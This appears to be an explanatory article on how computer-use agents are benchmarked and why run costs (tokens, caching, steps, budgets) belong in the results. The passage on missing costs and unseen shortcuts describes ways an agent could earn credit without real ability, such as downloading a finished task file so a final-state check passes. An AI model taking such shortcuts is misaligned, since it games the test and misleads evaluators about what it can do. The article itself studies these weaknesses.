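# Cost and Shortcuts in the Evaluation of Computer-Use Agents

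## What is a computer-use agent, and how is it scored?

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Given a job in ordinary language, it clicks, types and scrolls until it determines that the job is done. Because it uses the same windows and menus as a person, it can work with programs that have no special connection for other software, so in principle it can take on most office work. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), the paper behind one of the field's main tests, lists Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex among the commercial systems that already browse the web, manage files and operate desktop applications.

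Researchers use benchmarks to compare these agents. A benchmark is a set of tasks plus a rule for deciding whether an agent completed each one. The headline result is usually the success rate, the share of tasks counted as completed. It doesn't measure the resources the agent used or whether the agent did the tasks as the benchmark's designers intended.

### The loop

A run begins with a written instruction and a computer in a prepared state, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs as a program on another computer). Control software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the instruction. The model returns some text, often including its reasoning, and an action such as a click at particular coordinates. The software performs the action, waits briefly for the screen to update, takes a new screenshot and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns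 a message that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on steps or time. The full record of the run's screenshots, text and actions is called its trajectory.

Computer-use agents spend most of their time waiting for the model. *CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on typical set-ups the next screenshot arrives 2 to 3 seconds after an action. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) timed each part of a step in the open-source agent S2 and in similar systems: looking up information, planning, finding the right coordinates, acting, taking the screenshot and reflecting on the result. Planning and reflection, which both call a language model, took 75% to 94% of the total time. Those calls also got slower as a task went on, presumably because each one included a longer history.

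The prompts, tools and control code around the model are called the harness, or in some papers the scaffold. Developers use it to choose how many steps to allow, how much of the history to resend, and whether the model gets only a screenshot or also the accessibility tree, the structured list of buttons and text fields that an operating system keeps for screen readers. These choices change scores, so a benchmark score applies to a model in a particular harness. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks when it could take one action per call, and 18.2% when it could send several at once. The difference is only about five of the 108 tasks, so it should be treated with caution, but the model and the tasks were the same in both runs.

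Providers bill model calls by the token, a small unit of text or image data. Input tokens are what the model reads, including screenshots, and output tokens are what it writes, including its reasoning. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for one of the strongest models on sale in late 2026, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 and $50. Suppose one call in the middle of a task sends 50,000 tokens of instructions, history and screenshots to Fable 5.2 and gets 1,000 tokens back. The input costs 40 cents and the output 4 cents. But much of that input repeats the previous call, and Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens for input it has cached. If all 50,000 tokens came from the cache, the input would cost one cent.

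### One task from start to finish

OSWorld, the benchmark that most of this literature uses, includes the task "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please." Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses this task as an example in a review of the benchmark. The run starts on an Ubuntu Linux virtual machine with a presentation already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint. The instruction does not name the file, so the agent has to work out from the screen which slides the user means.

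In a straightforward attempt, the model could scroll to the bottom of the slide panel, click the second-to-last slide, then hold Shift and click the last one. It would then pick the duplicate command from the menu, check the next screenshot to see whether two new slides have appeared, save the file and report that it is done. In OSWorld, the model writes each of these actions as Python code that uses pyautogui, a package for controlling the mouse and keyboard.

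Each OSWorld task has its own checker, a script that tests whether the machine is in a target state after the agent stops. In this example, the target is a presentation with the right two slides duplicated. The script doesn't check how the agent got there, and as Epoch AI points out, an agent isn't penalized for taking steps the designers never expected. It could edit the file with a few lines of code instead of using the slide panel and get the same score.

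Even this small request is ambiguous, because the copies could follow the originals as a pair or each copy could sit beside its own original. A strict script might accept only one arrangement. Epoch AI found that guessing the intended reading was surprisingly often the hardest part of an OSWorld task. It also judged that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to invalidate them, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks.

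### Scripts, judging models and part marks

A script that inspects the machine's state costs little to run and always gives the same result for the same state, but it tests only what its author thought to test. In one OSWorld task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the agent must zoom out a little. The script checks only that the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass. Scripts can also be too strict. In another task, the user asks for rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of next month, but the script requires a 12 PM time for both days, which the user never mentioned.

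Alternatively, a second AI model, called a judging model, can read the trajectory, including screenshots, and decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Benchmarks on live websites often need one because their designers cannot check a real shop's database to see whether an order went through. A judging model can also detect how the agent reached its result, which a check of the final state cannot do. However, the verdict is one model's interpretation of another's work, and it may change if a different judging model is used.

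OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, scores tasks mostly with scripts. It uses judging models where a script would not work, such as when deciding whether an edited image looks as the user wanted or whether an email suits its context. These models fill in yes-or-no checklists about the outcome. The designers accepted a judging prompt only after it was consistently accurate on labelled examples, including wrong results that resemble right ones. Judging models account for 11.53% of all points and at most half the points on any single task.

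OSWorld 2.0 also changed its scoring. Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same result to an agent that fails at the last step of a long task and one that does nothing useful. OSWorld 2.0 therefore splits each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and reports two numbers. The partial-credit score is the average over all tasks of *c*, the share of a task's checkpoint marks that the agent earned, from 0 to 1. The success rate is the share of tasks on which *c* is exactly 1. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page defines it as the share of tasks on which every checkpoint passes.

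An agent's partial-credit score and success rate can differ widely. An agent that missed one of 27 equal checkpoints on every task would have a partial-credit score of 96% and a success rate of zero. Agents can also rank differently on the two measures. In the paper's own runs with several actions per call, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Comparing one agent's partial-credit score with another's success rate is a mistake, and the way developers publish their results makes it easy to do.

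### The main benchmarks

XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, released the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024. Its *OSWorld* page lists 369 tasks across web and desktop applications, but most evaluators run 361 because eight need a Google Drive account. The tasks are short: half need at most about six clicks, keystrokes or text entries, only about 12% need more than twenty, and the median person took two minutes. About 8% are deliberately impossible, and the agent earns credit for saying so. People completed 72.36% of the original tasks, while the best model at release completed 12.24%.

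XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) announced a repaired version of OSWorld on 28 July 2025. The revision changed most of the instructions and checking scripts, and Epoch AI found that the lab had since rewritten about another 10% of the instructions. These changes fixed real faults, but they make a rise in scores over time hard to interpret, since some of it may come from fairer tasks rather than better agents. About a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites, which change independently of the benchmark. Many authors still write "OSWorld" when they mean the revised version.

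OSWorld 2.0 followed in June 2026. It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as in the original. In one, the agent files a travel expense claim. It has to follow a written guide, find the right amounts among messy receipts, match them to a bank account, recover an employee's details from an earlier report and react to an email that arrives while it is working. When the evidence conflicts, it should ask the user. A second model with limited knowledge plays that role. The benchmark runs its own copies of 31 web services, such as email, banking and team chat, which keeps the tasks the same between runs and lets scripts inspect the results. Agents get up to 500 steps. No model in the paper's plot of results by task length finished a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

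Two other benchmarks cover only the web. WebArena gives agents working copies of sites such as an online shop, a forum and a code-hosting service, and mainly checks the agent's answer or the resulting state of the site. Its tasks are mostly short, like those of the first OSWorld. Online Mind2Web sends agents to real public websites and uses a model to judge the trajectory. This is more realistic, but sites change their layouts or block automated visitors, so the task may not be the same in two runs a month apart.

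### Scores in late 2026

Agents have passed the human reference score on OSWorld-Verified. Aggarwal and colleagues list four models from four developers with reported success rates between 78.7% and 86.1%, against 72.4% for people. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a company's copy of the official results from August 2026, ranks Intelligence-Indeed Agent first, at 90.2%. The comparison with people is loose, because the human figure comes from college students who worked on the original 2024 tasks, some of which were broken. People might well do better on the repaired set.

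Scores on OSWorld 2.0 are also rising quickly, from a much lower start. The best success rate at its release was 20.6%, from Claude Opus 4.8. By early December 2026, Claude Opus 5 was at 44.33% on the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard kept by Snorkel AI, which supported the benchmark's development. The leaderboard also lists Opus 5 at 31.43% with the same effort and tool settings, and does not explain the difference. Changes to the tasks could be part of it. *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) reproduces results that Anthropic obtained on an August release of the tasks, including 41.7% for Fable 5.1 and 39.6% for Opus 5, and warns that the task files differ from earlier ones. OpenAI adds that Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. Every later figure is well above 20.6%, so I would say there has been progress since June, but these results don't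 establish its exact size.

For the newest models, developers have published only partial-credit scores, not success rates. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the subset of OSWorld 2.0 that works without internet access. Anthropic reports 89.3% for Fable 5.2 and 79.5% for Astra on the offline set of a later version, OSWorld 2.1. Comparing 89.3% with Opus 5's success rate of 44.33% would wrongly suggest that performance had doubled. Opus 5's partial-credit score in the same leaderboard row was already 77.67%.

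| Benchmark and version | Agent | Success rate | Partial credit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | not used | Yutori |
| OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | not used | Yutori |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | *OSWORLD 2.0* |
| OSWorld 2.0, leaderboard in December 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 44.33% | 77.67% | Snorkel AI |
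| OSWorld 2.0, August 2026 tasks, Anthropic's run | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Zeeb |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set | Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 89.3% | Anthropic |

### Missing costs and unseen shortcuts

One of the two main criticisms of these rankings is that developers rarely publish what a run cost. The top 17 of the 24 rows in Snorkel AI's main table have no cost figure, and the OSWorld-Verified table that Yutori copies has columns for the step limit and the number of runs but none for money or time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is an exception, as it records cost alongside accuracy. Missing costs matter because spending varies so much. In the June runs of OSWorld 2.0, it ranged from about $2.40 per task for MiniMax M3 to about $76 for Claude Opus 4.8. Aggarwal and colleagues believe that research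 on speed and cost has trailed research on capability, partly because every group runs its agents on different infrastructure.

The other complaint is that evaluators seldom find out whether an agent took a shortcut, meaning a way to earn credit without the ability the benchmark claims to measure. OSWorld 2.0 does report a search for shortcuts before release. In one example, a task asks for the shortest walking route, but a driving route would also earn credit if the script checked only the waypoints. In the original OSWorld, the task files are public and the virtual machines are online, so an agent could in principle download the finished file and put it in place. Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done this, but a script that inspects only the final state would pass the downloaded file, and someone would have to read the trajectory to notice.

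## Why report cost as well as accuracy?

This argument usually starts with *AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper from Princeton University about AI agents in general, mainly ones that write code, answer questions or browse the web. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers across the field tended to build elaborate agents and announce record accuracy without reporting what the agents cost to run.

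Their objection starts from the fact that a language model picks its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can end differently. If the task offers a way to check answers, a developer can rerun the model until it gets one right. Kapoor and colleagues point to AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to 0% without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million, though the model itself had not improved.

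Higher accuracy can therefore come from a better agent or just from spending more money. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators must control for cost "even if we ultimately don't care about cost", because otherwise they can't tell which design ideas work.

### Published agents against simple retries

To test this, they used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The problem statements include a few example tests, and a separate set of tests determines the score. They took three published agents that run their code on the example tests and respond when it fails. LDB debugs the code, LATS searches through alternative ways of writing it, and Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again.

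They compared these with three much simpler strategies. "Retry" asks the same model again, up to five times in total, if the code fails an example test. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4. They ran every agent five times and averaged the results.

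| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the accuracy of LDB, the best of the published designs, for less than 40% of the cost. LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and scored five points lower. On average, LATS and Reflexion scored slightly lower than a single attempt by plain GPT-4, but the ranges over five runs overlap, so this doesn't show that their more complex designs reduced accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the comparison with older versions of the models, where LATS cost $360.

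Nobody had noticed this partly because the published comparisons were weak. The LDB paper reported an accuracy of 75.0% for GPT-4 alone, but Kapoor and colleagues measured 89.6%. A design that reaches 90% looks like a major improvement when compared with the lower figure.

The experiment has limits. HumanEval is easy, and Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether planning and reflection help on harder programming tasks. All three simple strategies also depend on the example tests. A computer-use agent rarely has similar tests to use, since an OSWorld script runs only after the agent has stopped.

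Extra attempts can raise scores even when a model isn't told whether its answers are right. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. They let models submit up to 999 answers per run, with or without feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the extra submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. But a run earned credit if any of its answers was right, and a user without an answer key couldn't tell which one that was. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, so part of the gain came from the generous scoring rule.

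A similar doubt applies to progress from year to year. The research group METR tracks the "time horizon" of AI agents, the length of task, in human working time, that they complete half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that if the cost of running agents grows faster than this horizon, they become less competitive with people even as they complete longer tasks. Part of the measured progress would then be due to what Ord calls "more and more lavish expenditure on compute". Rising costs alone don't prove this, though. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* distinguishes agents doing bigger jobs, for which a person would also charge more, from agents spending more relative to the human price of the same job, and only the latter fits Ord's concern.

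### Paying once to save on every run

Researchers who measure cost can try to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues did this on HotPotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. They counted an answer as correct if the agent retrieved all the articles the benchmark lists for that question. They started with DSPy, a programming framework that improves an agent by finding worked examples to put in its prompts. The examples raise accuracy, but the agent's owner pays for them on every call.

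DSPy's standard methods included up to eight examples regardless of length. Kapoor and colleagues instead searched for settings that kept accuracy high and the examples short, varying the temperature, the number and choice of examples, and whether to include formatting instructions. With GPT-3.5, this "joint optimization" cut the running cost by 53% at similar accuracy. With the open model Llama-3-70B, it cut the cost by 41%. Accuracy was 60.1%, compared with about 62% for the standard methods, but this difference was within the variation between runs.

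The search costs money. Kapoor and colleagues call this one-time expense the fixed cost, and the expense of each run the variable cost. If the fixed cost is *F* and the variable cost per task is *v*, then *n* tasks cost *F* + *vn*. For GPT-3.5, the simpler of DSPy's two methods had a fixed cost of about $0.03 and a variable cost of $0.00384 per question. Joint optimization had a fixed cost of $2.71 and a variable cost of $0.00174. It therefore cost $2.68 more up front but saved $0.0021 per question. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that the savings would cover the extra fixed cost after 1,275 questions, or 1,332 for Llama.

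Most agent benchmarks have only a few hundred tasks, so a design that a developer has spent money tuning can look expensive if the evaluator charges all the tuning to a single pass through the benchmark. The same design may be the cheapest choice for a company that runs it a million times. But an evaluator who reports only the variable cost leaves out what the developer spent on tuning to lower it, which matters to anyone who would have to repeat the tuning for a different job.

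### The Pareto frontier

Choosing between two agents is easy when one is both cheaper and more accurate, but usually the more accurate one costs more. The Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent, or mix of agents, beats on both accuracy and cost.

The words "or mix of agents" are needed because a mix can beat an agent that no single agent beats. Suppose agent X completes 60% of tasks at $1 per task, Y completes 80% at $3, and Z completes 68% at $2.50. Neither X nor Y beats Z outright, because X is less accurate and Y costs more. But a user could toss a coin to decide whether X or Y gets each task. Over many tasks, this would average 70% accuracy at $2 per task, which is better than Z on both counts, so Z is not on the frontier.

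More generally, a user who gives Y a share *p* of the tasks gets 60 + 20*p* percent accuracy at a cost of 1 + 2*p* dollars. On a graph with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, these mixes form a straight line from X to Y. The convex hull of a set of agents is the tightest outline without dents around their points. Kapoor and colleagues use the upper-left edge of that outline as the frontier.

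This rule removes plain GPT-4 from the HumanEval frontier, even though no simple strategy in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. A user who sent 56% of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would match GPT-4's 89.6% for about $1.49 instead of $1.93. LDB with GPT-4 stays on the frontier if only averages are compared, because it scored 0.1 points more than warming. That difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, and few buyers would pay two and a half times as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues therefore rule out an agent only if another does significantly better.

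The frontier narrows the choice, but a buyer still has to pick a point on it. METR (2026) lists several ways to combine score and spending, including subtracting the cost from the result's value. If a completed task is worth *V* dollars and a failed one does no damage, X earns 0.6*V* − 1 per task and Y earns 0.8*V* − 3. They tie at *V* = $10, so X is the better buy below that and Y above it. No value of *V* makes Z the best of the three. If failures do damage, for example by sending a customer the wrong invoice, Y becomes the better buy at a lower *V*.

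### Dollars, tokens or compute?

Dollar figures go out of date. When Kapoor and colleagues ran their tests in April 2024, OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and $10 for its newest one. Different companies also charge different amounts to run the same open model. Kapoor and colleagues propose that evaluators publish the number of input and output tokens along with the dollars, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. They built a simple web page that does the calculation.

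The ratio between two agents' costs can stay accurate for longer than the costs themselves. Nearly all the cost of running the GPT-4 agents in the table came from calls to GPT-4, so a cut in its price would have lowered their costs by about the same proportion, and LATS would still have cost about 55 times as much as warming. Cost comparisons between different companies' models can go out of date more easily, because one company can cut its prices and suddenly move up the ranking.

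Some researchers would rather not measure cost in dollars, and Kapoor and colleagues partly agree. They separate model evaluation, which tests what changes to a model or its training improve it, from downstream evaluation, which helps someone decide which system to use in a product. Dollars are a poor unit for model evaluation because the results change as prices fall, and a large company may look better merely because it buys hardware in bulk. It is more sensible to hold the amount of training compute constant. Dollars do suit downstream evaluation, since a buyer will pay the actual price, including any bulk discounts.

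Technical measures used in place of cost can mislead buyers. The French company Mistral advertised its Mixtral 8x22B model with a chart that used "active parameters", the part of a model used to process each token, as a stand-in for cost. On that measure, an earlier Mixtral model was level with Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one hosting company charged twice as much for the Mixtral model.

A benchmark can also distort cost through the way it poses its tasks, even if the evaluator records all spending. NovelQA tests whether models can answer questions about whole novels. One approach gives the model the full text, and another, retrieval, gives it only a few relevant passages. Kapoor and colleagues found the two equally accurate, at about 68%, but the full-text approach cost $99.80 in total and retrieval cost $52.80. NovelQA asks all the questions about a novel at once, so the model processes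 the text only once. If a reader asked one question at a time, as real readers would, a question on a new novel would cost about $1.12 with the full text and $0.05 with retrieval. The full-text approach would then cost about 22 times as much as retrieval, rather than about twice as much. Buyers therefore have good reason to check whether a benchmark's workload resembles their own before they rely on its cost figures.

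### How much should an agent be allowed to spend?

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have another reason to distrust cost limits. They want to know what a model could do for an attacker willing to pay, and a tight limit may stop a run shortly before it succeeds.

In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security company Irregular argued for reporting cost as well as accuracy. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt at hacking tasks, and the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget passed 10 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate, so later gains cost more. Three more gains of that size take eight times the tokens. Still, the average attempt cost only about $10. AISI argues that policymakers and developers need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not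 point estimates at fixed budgets".

A later post, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, reports that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model had an 80% chance of success on hacking tasks that take a person about 40 minutes. With 50 million, it had the same chance on tasks that take a person about 4 hours. If the score is still rising when the evaluator stops, AISI treats it as a lower bound on the model's ability. The 500-step limit in OSWorld 2.0 could have a similar effect on its longest workflows, but AISI has checked the link between task length and tokens only for hacking and software engineering.

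In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) defend budget caps from the perspective of people who run security teams. They call tests with generous budgets "useful but incomplete", because a team that investigates break-ins all day pays for every step its agent takes. They compared models at fixed dollar limits on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges, and on 31 questions about break-ins recorded in a public set of security logs. They also replayed finished runs as if the agent had been cut off at $0.80 per task.

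The results on the hacking challenges support AISI's side of the argument. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 55.6% within $0.80 and 74.4% within the full limit of $2.10. An evaluator who stopped at $0.80 would have missed about a quarter of the challenges it solved within $2.10, and even that limit is well below AISI's average of $10. GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 points from the higher limit, so the lower cap also distorted the gap between the two models.

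In the investigations, by contrast, higher spending limits raised scores only slightly. Opus 4.8 earned 91.3% of the points within $0.80 and 93.9% with more money. Raising the limit for DeepSeek v4 Flash from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Kassianik and colleagues think this is because the extra money often went to more searches after the agent had already missed the key piece of evidence. Alternatively, some models may have remembered answers that they would otherwise have had to spend money finding, since the questions and answers are public and both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 earned at least half the points without using any tools.

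McFadyen and colleagues found the same unevenness in other fields when they compared the token budgets that evaluators typically use with much larger ones. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, though with only twelve problems. Raising it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. None of their benchmarks involved operating a graphical interface, so evaluators have to run tests on computer-use tasks to find the right budget for a computer-use agent.

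Given results like these, it seems better to report a curve of score against spending than to argue over one correct limit. Noam Brown, an AI researcher, called for such curves in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, and wants AI developers' safety frameworks to account for heavy spending. McFadyen and colleagues recommend the same kind of curve and point out that its cheap end also matters for safety, since it indicates how many others could do what a well-funded group could do with the model at the expensive end.

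METR (2026) already uses dollars to measure one safety question, how far AI agents could speed up AI research. It estimates an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which hiring people becomes a better use of money than running agents. Its example is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed very roughly $2,500 of labor for each 1% improvement. METR spent over $10,000 on agents and put their expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. An accuracy score at one generous budget would not have shown that the agents lost their advantage at such low spending.

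Someone drawing a curve still has to decide where it ends. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, joelbkr suggests letting the agent spend until its performance levels off or, for those who care about cost, until it has spent more than a person would on the same task. The first rule works only if performance does level off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports plateaus for models from every period it covers, but all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues tested on AISI's hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. Irregular prefers the budget with the lowest cost per success, meaning the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. That budget is sensible for a buyer, but a safety evaluator who stopped there could miss the rare and expensive successes that a determined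 attacker would pay for.

It also matters whether the agent knows its budget. METR notes that a person with one day plans differently from a person with a week, and that agents should ideally know their budget too. The agents in the study by Kassianik and colleagues didn't know theirs. An agent that knew it had only 80 cents might have taken a more direct route, so cutting off a finished run at 80 cents may understate what the agent could do for that amount.

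Full curves are expensive to produce. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that one pass through SWE-bench, which has over 2,000 programming tasks, could cost more than $8,000 with a limit of $4 per task. They suspect this expense is why so few agent papers include error bars. Costs have since risen. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made a large advance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, the standard run cost $26,098, according to R&D World. AISI is now trying to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs.

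## How is the cost of a run measured?

Researchers report the cost of a run in dollars, tokens, steps, model calls or elapsed time. These measures can rank agents differently, and none covers everything a user pays for.

The dollar cost reported for a run is usually the charge for model calls. Aggarwal and colleagues, who built the test platform cua-speedrun, add up the cost of every model request in a task, using either the charge recorded by the provider or one calculated from token counts and current prices. Their total excludes the machine hosting the virtual desktop, server rental for open models, task set-up and any calls to a judging model.

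Token counts stay valid when prices change, but a total that mixes input, output and cached tokens can't be converted to dollars. Providers also count images differently. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives a rule of one token per 28-by-28-pixel patch, or 1,369 tokens for a 1024-by-1024 image. OpenAI's *image cost calculator* shows 1,229 for the same size.

Steps are easy to count, but researchers disagree about what a step is. Aggarwal and colleagues define it as one request to the desktop, which may contain several actions. If an agent clicks a field, types a name and presses Enter in one request, that is one step and three actions. One model response can also lead to several requests. On their OSWorld tasks, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at its highest reasoning setting averaged 26 model responses, 70 steps and 146 actions. Other researchers might call any of these the number of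 steps.

Counting steps or calls also gives a small model's step the same weight as a large model's. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) let a small model do the routine work and brought in a larger one when the run seemed stuck or failed a check at a milestone. This cut the cost by up to 74.6% at a similar success rate, a saving that could be entirely absent from a step count.

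Elapsed time matters most to someone waiting for the result, and it can rise while the dollar cost falls. Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.3 generated similar numbers of tokens per task at their highest settings, about 10,700 and 11,500. Version 1.3 cost $0.16 instead of $1.69 but took 612 seconds instead of 417.

### Why long runs are expensive

A harness normally resends the history at every step, so the model reads the first screenshot again on every later call. Let *p* be the number of tokens in the fixed prompt, which holds the instructions and tool descriptions, and let *s* be the number that each step adds. At step *k*, the model reads *p* + *ks* tokens. Over *n* steps, the total input is

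*np* + *s*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *np* + *sn*(*n* + 1)/2.

Doubling the number of steps doubles the first term and roughly quadruples the second, which makes up nearly all of the total in a long run.

If *p* = 2,000, *s* = 1,500 and input tokens cost $3 per million, a 30-step run uses 757,500 input tokens and costs about $2.27. A 60-step run uses 2,865,000 input tokens and costs about $8.60, nearly four times as much.

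The example uses realistic assumptions, not measurements. Anthropic's standard image setting shrinks a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot until it takes 1,560 tokens. Models with the high-resolution setting process it at full size, which takes about 2,690 tokens. With *s* = 2,700, the 30-step run would cost $3.95. The example leaves out the tokens the model writes. At 200 tokens per step and $15 per million, these would add 9 cents to the shorter run and 18 cents to the longer one.

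A later manuscript of *OSWorld-Human* found the same quadratic growth in the actual spending of GTA1, an agent that uses OpenAI's o3 model to generate four possible plans at every step and a judging model to choose one. The manuscript's average of $2.43 per task is doubtful because the charges in its table add up to about $307 for 39 tasks, or $7.87 each.

### Caching, dropping screenshots and batching

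With prompt caching, the provider stores its processing of the start of a prompt and charges less when the next call begins with exactly the same tokens. For models with an input price of $3 per million tokens, Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists $3.75 per million to write to the cache and $0.30, a tenth of the input price, to read from it. In the example, each step after the first would write 1,500 new tokens and read everything earlier from the cache. The 30-step run would then cost $0.39 and the 60-step run $1.18, so doubling the steps still triples the cost.

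Alternatively, the harness can drop old screenshots. The harness that Aggarwal and colleagues used for the open model Kimi K3 keeps the three most recent screenshots and condenses earlier steps into text. If each condensed step took 100 tokens, the two runs would cost $0.68 and $1.65 without caching.

These two savings conflict because a cache works only if the start of the prompt stays the same, and removing an old screenshot changes it. Anthropic warns that adding or removing an image anywhere invalidates the cached messages, though the fixed prompt can stay cached. With only the fixed prompt cached, the trimmed runs would cost $0.53 and $1.34, so keeping the whole history and caching it would be cheaper. At these prices, trimming at every step would start to save money only after about 96 steps. A harness could break the cache less often by dropping screenshots in groups.

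Batching means sending several actions per model call, which lowers *n*. If the agent sent three actions at a time and each call still added 1,500 tokens, 30 actions would need 10 calls and cost $0.31 without caching.

| Illustrative input cost | 30 actions | 60 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Resend the full history, one action per call | $2.27 | $8.60 |
| Drop old screenshots, no caching | $0.68 | $1.65 |
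| Drop old screenshots, cache the fixed prompt | $0.53 | $1.34 |
| Keep and cache the full history | $0.39 | $1.18 |
| Three actions per call, no caching | $0.31 | $1.07 |
| Three actions per call, cache the full history | $0.09 | $0.22 |

Batching helps only if the model can plan several actions from one screenshot. When Aggarwal and colleagues restricted GPT-6 Astra to one action per screenshot, its score stayed the same but its average time rose from 127 to 183 seconds. Kimi K3's results were mixed, and at one reasoning setting it was slower with batched calls.

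In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of caching on web research agents and found that it cut costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Caching only the fixed prompt saved about as much as caching everything. That result probably doesn't carry over to computer use, because their fixed prompt had 10,000 tokens and made up much of the input. In the 30-step example, the fixed prompt is only 8% of the input, and caching it alone would save about 7%.

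A developer can also lose the savings from caching without noticing. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agent projects. In 108 cases, the software produced no error. One agent put the current time in its fixed prompt, which changed the prompt on every call. Another deleted old images after three turns, so it repeatedly had to rebuild its cache. In 23 cases, caching worked but the software miscounted or misreported the cached tokens. An evaluator who relies on an agent's own token report could therefore publish the wrong cost even if the provider's bill is correct.

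### Failed runs and human checking

Failed runs can cost more than successful ones because a stuck agent often continues until it reaches the step limit. Wei and colleagues found that failed runs took 2.8 times as many steps as successful ones for the small model EvoCUA-8B and 2.5 times for Qwen3-VL-8B. Part of the gap may exist because harder tasks take longer and fail more often, but the failed runs also contained many more repeated actions.

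Under the token formula, this gap is wider in dollars than in steps. If a success takes 30 steps and a failure takes 84, the illustrative costs without caching are $2.27 and $16.57. An agent that succeeds half the time would cost $9.42 per attempt and $18.84 per completed task. An evaluator who averaged only the successful runs would report $2.27. Aggarwal and colleagues avoid this error by including failed runs in their averages. A reader still has to divide by the success rate to get the cost of a completed task.

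The price of a model call also doesn't include paying a person to check the work. If checking takes two minutes and the checker earns $30 an hour, it adds $1 per task, more than twice the cost of the cached 30-step run. On short tasks like those in OSWorld, checking could take about as long as doing the job by hand. A benchmark uses a script to check the result, so its costs don't include this expense, but an office would have to pay it or accept some undetected mistakes.

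### Comparing an agent's steps with a person's

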